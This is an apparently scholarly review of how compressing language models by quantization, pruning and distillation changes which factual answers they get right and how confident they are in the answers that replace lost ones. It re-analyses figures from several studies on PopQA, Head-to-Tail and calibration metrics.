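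Gains offset losses less well on TriviaQA at 4 bits, where the 70-billion-weight Llama gained a little over half as many answers as it lost. The gap is much wider under severe compression in the compression study by Wu and colleagues. With 2-bit AQLM, Llama kept 40.8% of its correct PopQA answers, or 10.6% of all questions. Its accuracy was 12.3%, so it must have gained answers to about 1.7% of the questions while losing 15.4%, or roughly one gain for every nine losses. A changed answer is rarely correct when the question doesn't come with a short list of options.

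On TriviaQA, the 70-billion-weight Llama lost about 3% of its correct answers at 4 bits, compared with 22.3% for the 8-billion-weight Llama on PopQA. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* found fewer flips on easier tests and in larger models, and both factors apply here. Before compression, the larger Llama got 82% of TriviaQA right, while the smaller one got 26% of PopQA right. The compression methods also differ, so the two results can't show how much each factor contributes.

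Later work examines the same changes at the level of single tokens. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gave 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models the same text as the originals, and checked at each position whether the most probable token had changed. The share of changed tokens closely matched a quantity called total variation:

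TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. Total variation is the amount of probability that compression moves between tokens. If the original gives two candidates 0.6 and 0.4 and the copy gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the total variation is 0.05. When total variation averages 0.05 over a text, about 5% of the top tokens change.

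Almeida Felicio also found that, where the top two candidates were close, compression narrowed the leader's margin about as often as it widened it. Compression therefore doesn't generally work against the original model's choice, which helps explain why some wrong answers turn into right ones. But a changed token may replace one name with another or only alter the phrasing, and the study doesn't determine which.

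*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) applies the flip count to models that choose an option in a single pass. Like *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, it separately measures the changes that occur without compression.

### Well-known facts on PopQA lose proportionally more

On PopQA, Wu and colleagues found that compressed models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on facts about famous subjects (head facts) than on facts about obscure ones (tail facts). Head facts were still the most accurate group at most settings short of collapse.

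The comparison uses a group's retention rate, which is its accuracy after compression divided by its accuracy before, and sets it against the rate for all questions:

shift = (group's retention − overall retention) × 100

Suppose a model gets 46% of head questions right and 16% of both middle and tail questions, for an overall accuracy of 26%. After compression, it gets 34%, 12% and 14% right, or 20% overall. It has kept 77% of its overall accuracy (20/26), 74% of its head accuracy and 88% of its tail accuracy. Measured against overall retention, the head shift is −3 points and the tail shift is +11. The compressed model is still far more accurate on head questions than on tail questions.

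The head shift is smaller in this example because most of the correct answers are in the head group, so that group's retention largely determines the overall rate. The same effect probably explains part of the pattern in the real results, where tail shifts on PopQA under 4:8 and 2:4 pruning ranged from +22.7 to +39.5 points, while head shifts ranged from −3.6 to −14.4.

On PopQA, the tail kept a larger share of its accuracy than the head in 104 of the 105 combinations. The exception was Qwen with 4-bit AWQ, where the two shares differed by 1.5 points. With GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant at 4 bits, retention was similar across the three groups, always within 5.3 points of the overall rate. Pruning could produce much wider gaps between tail and head, which for Gemma reached 52.7 points with ShortGPT and 53.1 points when SparseGPT removed 70% of the weights. The ShortGPT gaps peaked when 10% to 15%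 of the layers were removed and narrowed at 25%, where accuracy was low in every group.

Head-to-Tail gave less consistent results, as the counts below show.

| Number of combinations, out of 105 | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Tail keeps a larger share of its accuracy than head | 104 | 82 |
| Head loses a larger share of its correct answers than tail | 93 | 48 |

The two rows differ because retention counts gained answers, those that become correct after compression, and the loss rate does not. If the tail retains more of its accuracy than the head but loses at least as large a share of its correct answers, it must have gained more answers relative to its starting accuracy. This applies to at least 11 combinations on PopQA and 34 on Head-to-Tail, assuming both measures cover the same questions. The same gain also raises retention more in the tail, because accuracy starts lower there.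 In the example above, one extra point of accuracy would raise retention by about 6 points in the tail and 2 in the head. Much of the tail's apparent advantage on Head-to-Tail may therefore come from gained answers.

Gains can't explain the whole result on PopQA. When ShortGPT removed 5% of Llama's layers, the model lost 19.1% of its correct tail answers and 38% to 40% of its correct middle and head answers. Low starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the result either, because the uncompressed model was much less accurate on middle facts than on head facts, yet compression removed a similar share of the correct answers in both groups.

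One possible reason, which Wu and colleagues did not test, is that the few tail questions a model gets right may be unusually easy to guess. PopQA measures the subject's popularity, not the answer's. If a question asks which country an obscure village is in, a French-sounding name may be enough to suggest France. Such a guess could survive compression better than a fact the model has to recall about one person. Comparing head and tail questions of the same type, with equally common answers, would test this.

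### Why other studies find that most facts survive

In *The Cost of Compression* (2023), Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues studied how compression affects the knowledge stored in a model's weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied the same question with newer models in *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025). They asked four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, 9,696 questions about simple facts, such as who a person's father was. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

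| Model | Before compression | 8-bit GPTQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3% | 63.2% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.1% | 73.0% | 25.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.5% | 72.4% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.3% | 78.3% | 76.8% | 76.7% |

Apart from one extreme result, net accuracy barely changes at 8 bits and falls by 1 to 3 points at 4 bits. With 4-bit GPTQ, the smallest model's correct answers fell from 6,133 to 5,827, a difference of 306. The model could have lost 306 answers and gained none, or lost 1,306 and gained 1,000. We therefore can't tell from the study's accuracy figures whether the loss rate is 20% or more.

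The 14-billion-weight model's fall to 25.2% is hard to interpret. On another set of factual questions in the same study, this 4-bit version scored 32.2% on one type of question, where the original scored 35.2%, and 45.2% on another, where the original scored 40.5%. A model that had lost two thirds of its factual recall would be unlikely to do so well. The fall may be due to how the test that produced the 25.2% score was run or marked, but Wang and colleagues do not identify a cause.

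Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell more for types of facts on which the original model had room to improve. This seems to differ from the PopQA results, where the group with the highest accuracy lost proportionally more, but Wang and colleagues grouped questions by the kind of fact, such as a person's mother or an athlete's position, rather than by how well known the subject is. The two patterns could both hold if, for example, famous people's parents are harder to recall than their professions.

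*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) is a broader comparison that covers pruning, quantization and distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the original's outputs or internal signals. It reaches the more optimistic conclusion that compression largely preserves factual knowledge, while doing more damage to multi-step reasoning and to performance in other languages. On Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GPTQ retained 99.9% of the original's knowledge score and WANDA at 50% retained 83.7%. Wu and colleagues found that Llama lost 22.3% and 54.7% of its correct PopQA answers under the same two kinds of compression.

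The difference is probably due mainly to the choice of test. The "knowledge" score in *UNICOMP* averages multiple-choice benchmarks, some of which test common sense more than stored facts. A model can recognize the right option without being able to produce it, and random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test such as MMLU.

Guessing can inflate retention figures, as the study's MMLU scores show. Llama scored 61.4% before compression and 27.6% after WANDA pruning with a 2:4 pattern. The ratio of these scores gives a retention of 45%, although the pruned model was barely better than chance. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers retention to 7%. For WANDA at 50%, which scored 40.6%, the same correction lowers retention from 66% to 43%. That is close to the 45% of correct PopQA answers that Llama kept at the same level of pruning, but the match may be partly a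 coincidence because the two figures measure different things.

The correction makes no difference for 4-bit GPTQ, which left the MMLU score unchanged at 61.4%. Losses and gains may have cancelled out, as they nearly did for the smaller Llama 2 model on the same test. Von Rad and colleagues report scores for whole benchmarks without comparing individual answers, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

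The text used for pruning can also affect which abilities a model keeps. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text in SparseGPT's compression sample with mathematics and science questions, the pruned Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%, and it still did well on the knowledge tests. The same change did not significantly improve quantized models. Nobody in these studies tried the equivalent for factual recall, such as a sample rich in facts about people and places.

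The distilled models showed some of the largest differences between tests. Minitron-Depth, a student made by removing half of Llama's layers and training the rest, scored 60.9% on MMLU, almost the same as the original, but only 30.0% on GSM8K, where the original scored 76.8%. Training a student can replace old answers with new ones as well as restore lost ones, so a nearly unchanged score is even weaker evidence here that the individual answers are the same. Wu and colleagues did not include distillation, and none of these studies measured its loss rate on factual questions.

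## How confident are compressed models in the answers that replace lost ones?

After mild compression, Llama 3.1 had a median confidence of 0.46 to 0.60 in the wrong PopQA answers that replaced its correct ones. Wu and colleagues, who measured this, had already adjusted each model's scores to match its accuracy, so the compressed model is right about half the time when its confidence is 0.5. The model is therefore far from certain of the replacements, but confident enough that they don't stand out as doubtful. This supports a weaker claim than that of Wu and colleagues, who describe the result as overconfidence that persists under compression.

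### From raw scores to recalibrated confidence

Wu and colleagues computed the sequence confidence of the answer each model wrote. For a lost answer, the score is therefore for the wrong answer that replaced it. The right answer may still have scored almost as high, but the experiment didn't measure that.

The isotonic recalibration curves were fitted on one fifth of each question set, with a separate curve for each compressed model and for the base model. All the reported results come from the other four fifths, which had the same mix of head, middle and tail facts.

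Suppose a compressed model gives a wrong answer with a raw score of 0.85, and on the fitting questions, 55% of its answers with similar scores were right. The study records a confidence of 0.55 for that answer, but a program that displays raw scores would show 0.85.

Finally, they took the median confidence on lost answers for each popularity group. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama lost about 6 answers per 100 PopQA questions, so its three medians come from roughly 650 lost answers in total. Wu and colleagues plotted the spread of the values around each median but gave no margin of error for the medians. Small differences between medians are also less reliable because many answers share each step of an isotonic curve, so a median can jump to the next step when only a few answers change.

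The steps also let readers check the published figures. Each step's height is the share of right answers among the questions on it, so the model's mean confidence equals its accuracy across all the questions used for fitting. The two should be nearly equal on the remaining questions.

### Medians near one half after mild compression

The table gives Llama's median confidence in the new wrong answers at three mild settings.

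| Setting | PopQA: tail / middle / head | Head-to-Tail: tail / middle / head |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.50 / 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.67 |
| WANDA, 30% of weights removed | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.61 / 0.64 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 0.46 / 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.55 / 0.59 |

ShortGPT lost the most answers of the three and had the lowest confidence in their replacements. Confidence was 0.05 to 0.13 higher on Head-to-Tail than on PopQA, but each question set has its own curve for converting raw scores to confidence. The higher values mean that answers with similar raw scores were right more often on Head-to-Tail, and the raw scores themselves may not have been higher.

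In all six rows with three medians, the compressed models' confidence in their new errors rises from tail subjects to head subjects, which are the famous ones. With 4-bit GPTQ on PopQA, the head median is 1.2 times the tail median. The pattern is much weaker across the whole study. The head median was higher than the tail median in 55 of the 105 combinations of model and setting on PopQA, and in 78 of the 105 on Head-to-Tail. In several of Qwen's settings, the difference was small or reversed. The 105 combinations are not independent tests, because they come from three models that answered the same questions.

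### Confidence does not fall steadily as compression gets stronger

With GPTQ on Llama, confidence fell with each reduction in bits. The tail median confidence on PopQA was 0.50 at 4 bits, 0.38 at 3 bits and 0.03 at 2 bits, while the share of correct answers lost rose from 22% to 53% to 97%. The near-zero confidence at 2 bits came too late to be useful as a warning, because the model could by then answer only about 1% of the questions.

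Other results break the pattern:

- When ShortGPT removed 15% of Qwen's layers instead of 10%, the tail median on PopQA rose from 0.62 to 0.72. The loss rate also rose slightly, from 58.3% to 61.2%.
- Confidence was higher under 2:4 pruning than under 4:8 pruning, although 2:4 pruning destroys more answers. With WANDA, Llama lost 71.5% of its correct PopQA answers under the 2:4 pattern and 64.7% under 4:8.
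- At 2 bits, confidence fell to almost zero with GPTQ and AWQ but stayed around 0.4 with OmniQuant.

The median confidence of 0.4 for OmniQuant's replacement answers is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Llama got 26.0% of PopQA right before compression and at most 1.9% with 2-bit OmniQuant, so it lost at least 241 answers per 1,000 questions. If the median confidence in the replacements was 0.4, at least 120 of them had a confidence of 0.4 or more, and those values alone would add up to at least 48. After recalibration, the confidence values for all 1,000 questions should add up to roughly the number of right answers, which is 19 at most. Either the 0.4 figure applies to only some of the lost answers, or the recalibration curve didn't work for this model. The 2-bit GPTQ result passes the same check.

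Qwen's rise from 0.62 to 0.72 involves no such contradiction, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model became surer of its errors. Wu and colleagues fitted a new recalibration curve at each setting, so the curve may have changed rather than the raw scores. Each median also covers a different set of lost answers. For every 1,000 PopQA questions, Llama lost about 58 answers with 4-bit GPTQ and 138 with 3-bit GPTQ, so at least 80 of those lost at 3 bits had survived at 4 bits. Tracking the same questions through all the settings, with both raw and recalibrated scores, would show whether confidence itself rises or falls.

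### Why expected calibration error fell almost everywhere

Compressed models had lower expected calibration error than their base models in 100 of 105 combinations on PopQA and 95 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. The largest fall was 2.52 percentage points on PopQA and 1.79 on Head-to-Tail, while the largest rise was 0.43 on PopQA and 0.54 on Head-to-Tail. Taken at face value, these results mean that compression made the models slightly better calibrated.

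But Wu and colleagues calculated ECE after recalibrating both models, and recalibration can change it by far more than 2.52 points. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested an 8-bit version of the small Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice questions. The probability the model gave its chosen option had an ECE of 18.1 points. They then used half of the questions to fit a curve based on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. On the other half, ECE was 3.2 points. Entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.68, and the fitted curve could not improve that ranking. Much of the ECE that remains after recalibration depends on the curve. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, a curve based on entropy left an ECE of 7.3 points, and one based on three confidence measures left 2.1.

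Chance accounts for some of the rest, and it shrinks when a model is nearly always wrong. If a step of the curve rests on n questions and a share p of the answers are right, the typical sampling error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of accuracy on 280 questions is 3.0 percentage points when half of the answers are right and 0.6 points when 1% are. A collapsed model is easy to calibrate because almost all of its answers are wrong, and confidence near zero is appropriate for them. This helps explain why some of the largest falls in expected calibration error (ECE) occurred in collapsed models.

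The overall figure can also hide errors that differ by popularity. Wu and colleagues used one curve for all three groups. Suppose a model gives a raw score of 0.8 to equal numbers of head and tail answers, and 65% of the head answers but only 35% of the tail answers are right. The curve assigns 0.50 to both. Overall calibration looks perfect, but the model is underconfident by 15 points on head facts and overconfident by 15 points on tail facts.

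Their results by group suggest that such errors were present. On PopQA, the change in ECE within a popularity group ranged from −7.74 to +3.54 points. Since ECE can't go below zero, at least one base model had an ECE of 7.74 points or more in one group, even after recalibration. A median confidence of 0.50 on lost tail facts may therefore overstate or understate how often similar tail answers are right. Fitting a separate curve for each group would settle this, although the tail has few right answers to fit one to.

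### Are the models overconfident?

Recalibrated scores can't show whether compression made a model overconfident in the usual sense, which is that its confidence exceeds its accuracy over a broad set of answers. Recalibration removes most of that gap. For example, if a compressed model's answers with raw scores near 0.85 are right 55% of the time, the model is badly overconfident, but the fitted curve lowers those scores to about 0.55 before anyone looks at the lost answers.

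A perfectly calibrated model could have produced the medians for 4-bit GPTQ. Out of 1,000 PopQA questions, Llama lost about 58 answers and retained 202. Suppose all 58 wrong replacements had a confidence of 0.55. Calibration requires 55% of the answers at that confidence to be right, so the model would need about 71 right answers there. The 202 retained answers could supply them, leaving about 131 to balance other errors or to have higher confidence.

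A recalibrated confidence of 0.55 is still high for Llama. After recalibration, its mean confidence over all answers should be close to its accuracy, which was 26% before compression. A replacement for a lost answer therefore typically had about twice the confidence of Llama's average answer.

Wu and colleagues don't compare confidence on lost answers with that on retained answers, on errors that both models make, or in the base model's answers to the same questions. They scored the answers of both the base and the compressed models, so they had the data for all three comparisons. Their published figures do allow a rough estimate for the questions that the base model already got wrong:

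| Llama with 4-bit GPTQ, per 1,000 PopQA questions | Answers | Mean confidence | Sum of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | at most 0.26 | at most 260 |
| Lost | 58 | about 0.55 | about 32 |
| Retained | 202 | at least 0.55 | at least 111 |
| Base model already wrong | 740 | at most 0.16 | at most 117 |

The last row is the total minus the lost and retained answers. The calculation assumes that compression didn't raise accuracy, that mean confidence on lost answers is close to the median, and that confidence was at least as high on retained answers as on lost ones. If mean confidence on retained answers were only 0.45, the limit in the last row would rise to 0.19.

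On these assumptions, Llama was about three times as confident in the answers that replaced lost ones as in its answers to questions that the base model couldn't answer. A confidence threshold that catches most of the old errors could therefore miss many of the new ones. Differences between the questions may explain the gap, so the gap doesn't show that compression raised the model's confidence.

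No similar estimate is possible for retained answers. Their mean confidence could be close to 0.55, which would make confidence nearly useless for detecting a loss, or close to 0.9, which would make it a good signal. This is the most important gap in the study, and reporting one more median for each setting would largely fill it.

The comparison with the base model is also missing, so it is unclear whether compression lowered Llama's confidence on the lost questions. Confidence may have fallen to 0.55 from a higher value such as 0.85, or the base model may already have been at 0.55, in which case compression changed the answers but not the confidence.

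With 4-bit GPTQ, the median confidence of the replacement answers was at least 0.50 in all three popularity groups, so at least half of the 58 new errors per 1,000 questions had a confidence of 0.50 or more. A filter set at 0.50 would therefore let through wrong answers to about 29 questions per 1,000 that the base model answered correctly. Very confident errors must be less common, because no group's median was above 0.60, so at most half of the replacements had a confidence above 0.60, and a calibrated model is wrong on only one in ten answers at a confidence of 0.9.

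Some of these errors may be correct answers, because the marking rule rejects any wording that isn't on its list. The compressed model may well be confident in such answers. Reading a sample of the most confident replacements would show how much they raise the medians.

### What other studies add

No other study published by December 2026 appears to report confidence on lost answers separately. In their review of earlier work, Khan and T note that researchers studying changed answers have generally averaged them over a whole benchmark to judge a compression method.

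The closest evidence comes from *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). They quantized eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights to 4 bits and measured confidence separately for right and wrong answers, before and after compression. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to the option it chooses from a short list, without recalibration. The table shows averages for two groups of tests and two kinds of 4-bit quantization, GPTQ and NF4. The compression sample for GPTQ was random question-and-answer text.

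| Tests | Quantization | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, answerability and truthfulness | None | 64.8% | 0.836 | 0.723 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 63.2% | 0.809 | 0.704 |
| | NF4, 4-bit | 62.4% | 0.835 | 0.723 |
| Six other tests with answer options | None | 72.3% | 0.842 | 0.707 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 68.8% | 0.806 | 0.682 |
| | NF4, 4-bit | 69.5% | 0.835 | 0.710 |

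The uncompressed models already gave their wrong answers a confidence of about 0.7. GPTQ lowered this slightly, and NF4 left it almost the same. Confidence in right answers fell by up to 0.04, and the gap between right and wrong answers narrowed by at most about 0.01. Yang, Hou and colleagues emphasize that this separation can get worse while average confidence looks stable, but the effect is small in these figures. The figures don't support the idea that 4-bit compression generally makes models much more confident in their errors.

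A larger effect on lost answers is still possible, because the wrong answers after compression include both old errors and new ones. If the new errors made up a fifth of the total and their confidence was 0.10 higher than that of the old ones, they would raise the average confidence by only 0.02. The confidence levels also can't be compared with those on PopQA, because the chosen option in a two-option question has a probability of at least 0.5, whereas the confidence of a free-text answer can be close to zero.

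*Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) covers 12 models with 1 to 70 billion weights, including the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For each multiple-choice question, it builds a set of options meant to contain the right one 90% of the time, where larger sets indicate greater uncertainty. The results are averages over all questions, so the average set size could stay the same even if a model became more uncertain on the answers it retained and less uncertain on those it lost.

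*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* tracks individual answers through compression, but it reports the original model's confidence, measured before the answers changed. In a larger model with 27 billion weights, the original confidence was below 0.7 for 79% and 89% of the answers that changed under two 4-bit formats. Those formats changed only 28 and 4 of the 19,233 answers in which the original model was at least 90% confident. If Llama behaves similarly on PopQA, it was uncertain about many of its lost answers before compression, and a confidence of 0.5 to 0.6 in their replacements might be no lower than the base model's confidence in the right answers.

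## Does compression make a model's confidence less reliable overall?

Compressing a model to 4 or 8 bits usually changes its overall calibration by a few percentage points at most, and the direction of the change varies between studies. These studies compare confidence with accuracy over all answers, without separating out the answers lost to compression. Their results matter to anyone who applies one confidence threshold to every question.

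### Early results from multiple-choice tests

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, compared 13 open models before and after 4-bit GPTQ quantization. The models came from the BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA families and had between 125 million and 13 billion weights. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the option it chose, without recalibration.

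The table gives results in percent for HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short text.

| Model | Right option, before | Right option, 4-bit | Wrong choices, before | Wrong choices, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | 46.2 | 45.2 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 50.4 | 49.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.1 | 59.7 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 56.8 | 53.7 | 95.3 | 95.1 |

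The first pair of columns shows the average probability that each model assigns to the true answer across all questions, including those on which it prefers another option. These models put nearly all of the probability on one option, so the average is almost the same as accuracy, which was 56.9% for LLaMA before compression. Proskurina and colleagues describe the falls in this average as a loss of confidence in the true answer, but LLaMA's fall of 3.1 points mostly means that it got about 3 more questions in 100 wrong, not that it became more hesitant about the answers it still got right.

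LLaMA's average confidence in its wrong choices stayed near 95% after compression. Unless its confidence in the old errors rose, it must have been about as confident in the new ones. However, the figures imply that its average confidence was about 98% when it was right, so its confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers even before compression.

Compression generally increased calibration error. LLaMA's error on HellaSwag, for example, rose from 37.8 to 41.9 points. But on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the error fell by 2.9 points for the smallest BLOOM model and 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model. LLaMA's confidence in its wrong BoolQ answers fell from 67.8% to 63.6%, but the 1.1-billion-weight BLOOM model's rose from 69.2% to 72.1%.

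Compression changed confidence most on questions where the original model had little of it. Part of this follows from how models turn raw scores into probabilities. With two options, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes a probability p by about

p(1 − p) × δ

The same disturbance therefore moves a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as far as one of 0.99. Proskurina and colleagues also found that compression changed the probabilities less in larger models, although LLaMA's probabilities changed more than those of other models its size.

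### Small average changes and a few large ones

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that quantization caused no substantial overall change in confidence or calibration. They tested Phi-2, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two Qwen2.5 models at 8 and 4 bits, on five tasks with one-word answers. Average confidence tended to be slightly lower at 4 bits.

The largest drop in confidence was 13%, for the 4-bit Llama 2 on a test of recognizing toxic comments, where its accuracy fell by 14%. When confidence and accuracy fall together, calibration may hardly change, so the drop isn't evidence that confidence became less reliable. Confidence fell by 6% to 11% for three other combinations of model and task.

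Compression raised calibration error in some cases and lowered it in others. The error stayed level or rose in the Qwen models and tended to fall in Mistral. In Llama 2, it fell consistently at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it rose on some tasks and fell on others. Singh and Sajjad cite Proskurina and colleagues as finding that quantization improves calibration, but Proskurina and colleagues reported the opposite trend.

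Neither study tested whether its changes in calibration error were larger than chance would produce. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did so in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, for eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. They measured the change in ECE for each model on five tests at two levels of quantization, giving 80 changes in all. Only 11 had 95% intervals that excluded zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and 6 of the 11 were improvements. In 68 of the 80 cases, they could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction.

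The largest increase in ECE was 15.4 points, for a SmolLM2 model with 135 million weights on BoolQ at 4 bits. Its AUROC for telling "yes" questions from "no" questions was near 0.5 both before and after compression, so it was close to guessing. But compression reduced its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, while the right answer was "yes" 62% of the time. When Abbas and colleagues removed this shift by adding a constant to the model's scores, the increase became a decrease of 3.1 points. The second-largest increase, 3.7 points for Llama 3.2 1B on the same test, became a decrease of 0.8. In both cases, the increase in ECE came mostly from a new preference for one answer.

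The way researchers score the options can matter more than compression itself. Abbas and colleagues measured how 4-bit quantization changed the accuracy of one SmolLM2 model at choosing between a correct and a made-up answer. They used the same 2,000 questions each time:

| How the model's choice was scored | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token of each answer's text | +9.8 |
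| Total log-probability of each answer's text | +0.8 |
| Probability of the letter A or B, original order | −13.6 |
| Probability of the letter, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

Small models often favour the first or last option in a lettered list, and quantization changes that preference. Multiple-choice studies calculate confidence from the kinds of scores this preference affects, so two studies of the same model could get different calibration results just because they presented the options differently.

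The output of the 8-bit method in this study also depends on which questions the computer processes together. In six models, regrouping the questions changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers, which was 57% to 119% of the number that changed when the model went from 16 to 8 bits. Singh and Sajjad used the same method, so some of their 8-bit results may reflect how the questions were grouped. The 4-bit method barely had this problem.

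### An error bound that separates right and wrong answers

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that compression harms calibration, in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*. They compared 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with the originals and found higher calibration error in 41 of 48 measurements.

They used the Brier score and a new measure, the upper bound calibration error (UBCE):

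UBCE = P(wrong) × mean confidence when wrong + P(right) × (1 − mean confidence when right)

The first part grows when a model has high confidence in wrong answers, and the second when it has low confidence in right ones. MacroCE, from Si and colleagues, combines the same two parts but weights them equally. Splitting the error this way is useful because two compressed models with similar ECE can differ in whether right or wrong answers contribute most of the error, as Yang, Hou and colleagues point out.

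UBCE is also the average distance between confidence and outcome:

UBCE = (1/N) × Σ |cᵢ − zᵢ|

UBCE can't be lower than the Brier score, because squaring a distance between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. It also can't be lower than ECE, because opposite errors within a bin cancel in ECE but not in UBCE.

But UBCE is only a bound on calibration error, so it can improve while calibration gets worse. If a model is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6, its ECE is zero and its UBCE is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If it reports complete certainty instead, its ECE rises to 0.40 and its UBCE falls to 0.40. Whenever a model is right more than half the time, overconfidence lowers its UBCE. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, and it was worse after compression in 21 of 24 measurements.

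Zhong and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. In the first, they asked a model whether an answer was correct and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In the second, they showed the model alternative answers and asked it to state its confidence. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests, but the models wrote out their answers.

Each model then scored a shared pool of answers from all the models, including the uncompressed ones. This prevents differences in the models' own accuracy from distorting the comparison. But it also means the result measures how well a compressed model judges answers that often came from other models, while a user sees only the model's own answers.

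The size of the effect varied a lot. Mistral's errors rose or fell by less than 3% of their original value, while Llama's Brier score rose by as much as 48%. The 48 measurements have no margins of error, and they are not independent because they reuse three models and two question sets.

The Qwen comparison also has problems. According to the paper's list of models, one of the two compressed versions was made from the pretrained Qwen, but the original it was compared with had also been trained to follow instructions, which can change confidence by itself. Without the eight affected measurements, calibration was worse in 33 of the remaining 40.

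A second test covered six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. UBCE based on stated confidence was higher after compression in 8 of 12 cases. For the 7-billion-weight model with GPTQ, it rose 24%, from 0.357 to 0.441. The main results list a decrease of 1.6% for what appears to be the same comparison. Zhong and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy, which a different pool of answers might explain.

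### Can confidence still separate right answers from wrong ones?

A compressed model could become worse calibrated while its confidence still ranked answers as well as before. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) provides some evidence on this from one model, Llama 3 8B. A 5-bit and a 16-bit version gave free-form answers to the same 3,000 trivia questions, and Cacioli measured confidence from the token probabilities.

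The study uses two measures of how well confidence tracks correctness in each of four subjects. One is AUROC. The other, called M-ratio, comes from psychology and adjusts for how well the model performs on the task:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

d′ measures performance on the task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to track correctness as closely as the model's does. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means the model's confidence is as informative as we would expect from its performance.

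| Subject | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and literature | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.61 | 1.54 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.35 | 1.44 |

AUROC ranks the subjects in the same order at both precisions, but M-ratio ranks arts last at 5 bits and first at 16 bits. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio columns, while the published ranks give −0.2. The difference is unimportant with only four subjects.

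The reordering probably reflects M-ratio's instability more than any effect of compression. M-ratio is calculated by dividing by d′, so it becomes unstable when d′ is small, and d′ for science was below 0.5 in both versions. In arts, d′ was 0.89 at 5 bits and 0.56 at 16 bits, a difference that alone would make the ratio more than 50% higher at 16 bits.

The stable AUROC ranking is weak evidence too. Four subjects would keep the same order by chance one time in 24. Three of the 16-bit scores lie within 0.012 of each other, and each has a sampling error of about 0.02. Cacioli made the comparison to find out why a planned training experiment had failed, so it wasn't a test set up in advance. The program also sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable token, so two runs at the same precision would have differed too.

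The average AUROC, weighted by the number of questions, was 0.66 at 5 bits and 0.67 at 16 bits. Confidence was a mediocre guide to whether an answer was correct in both versions, and mild compression made little difference. This agrees with the small effect that Yang, Hou and colleagues found at 4 bits, though neither result rules out a larger problem with answers lost to compression.

### Why ECE rises in some studies and falls in others

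Wu and colleagues found lower ECE after compression in most of their settings. This seems to contradict the results of Proskurina and Zhong, but the studies measured calibration differently in nearly every respect.

| Study | Compression | Answers | Confidence | Calibration error after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues | 4-bit | Chosen from a list | Raw probability of the option | Mostly higher |
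| Singh and Sajjad | 8-bit and 4-bit | One word | Raw probability of the word | Higher or lower |
| Abbas and colleagues | 8-bit and 4-bit | Chosen from a list | Raw score of the option | Mostly little change |
| Zhong and colleagues | 4-bit | Written, from a list | Probability of "yes", or stated confidence | Mostly higher |
| Wu and colleagues | 35 settings, from mild to collapse | Free text | Recalibrated sequence confidence | Mostly lower |

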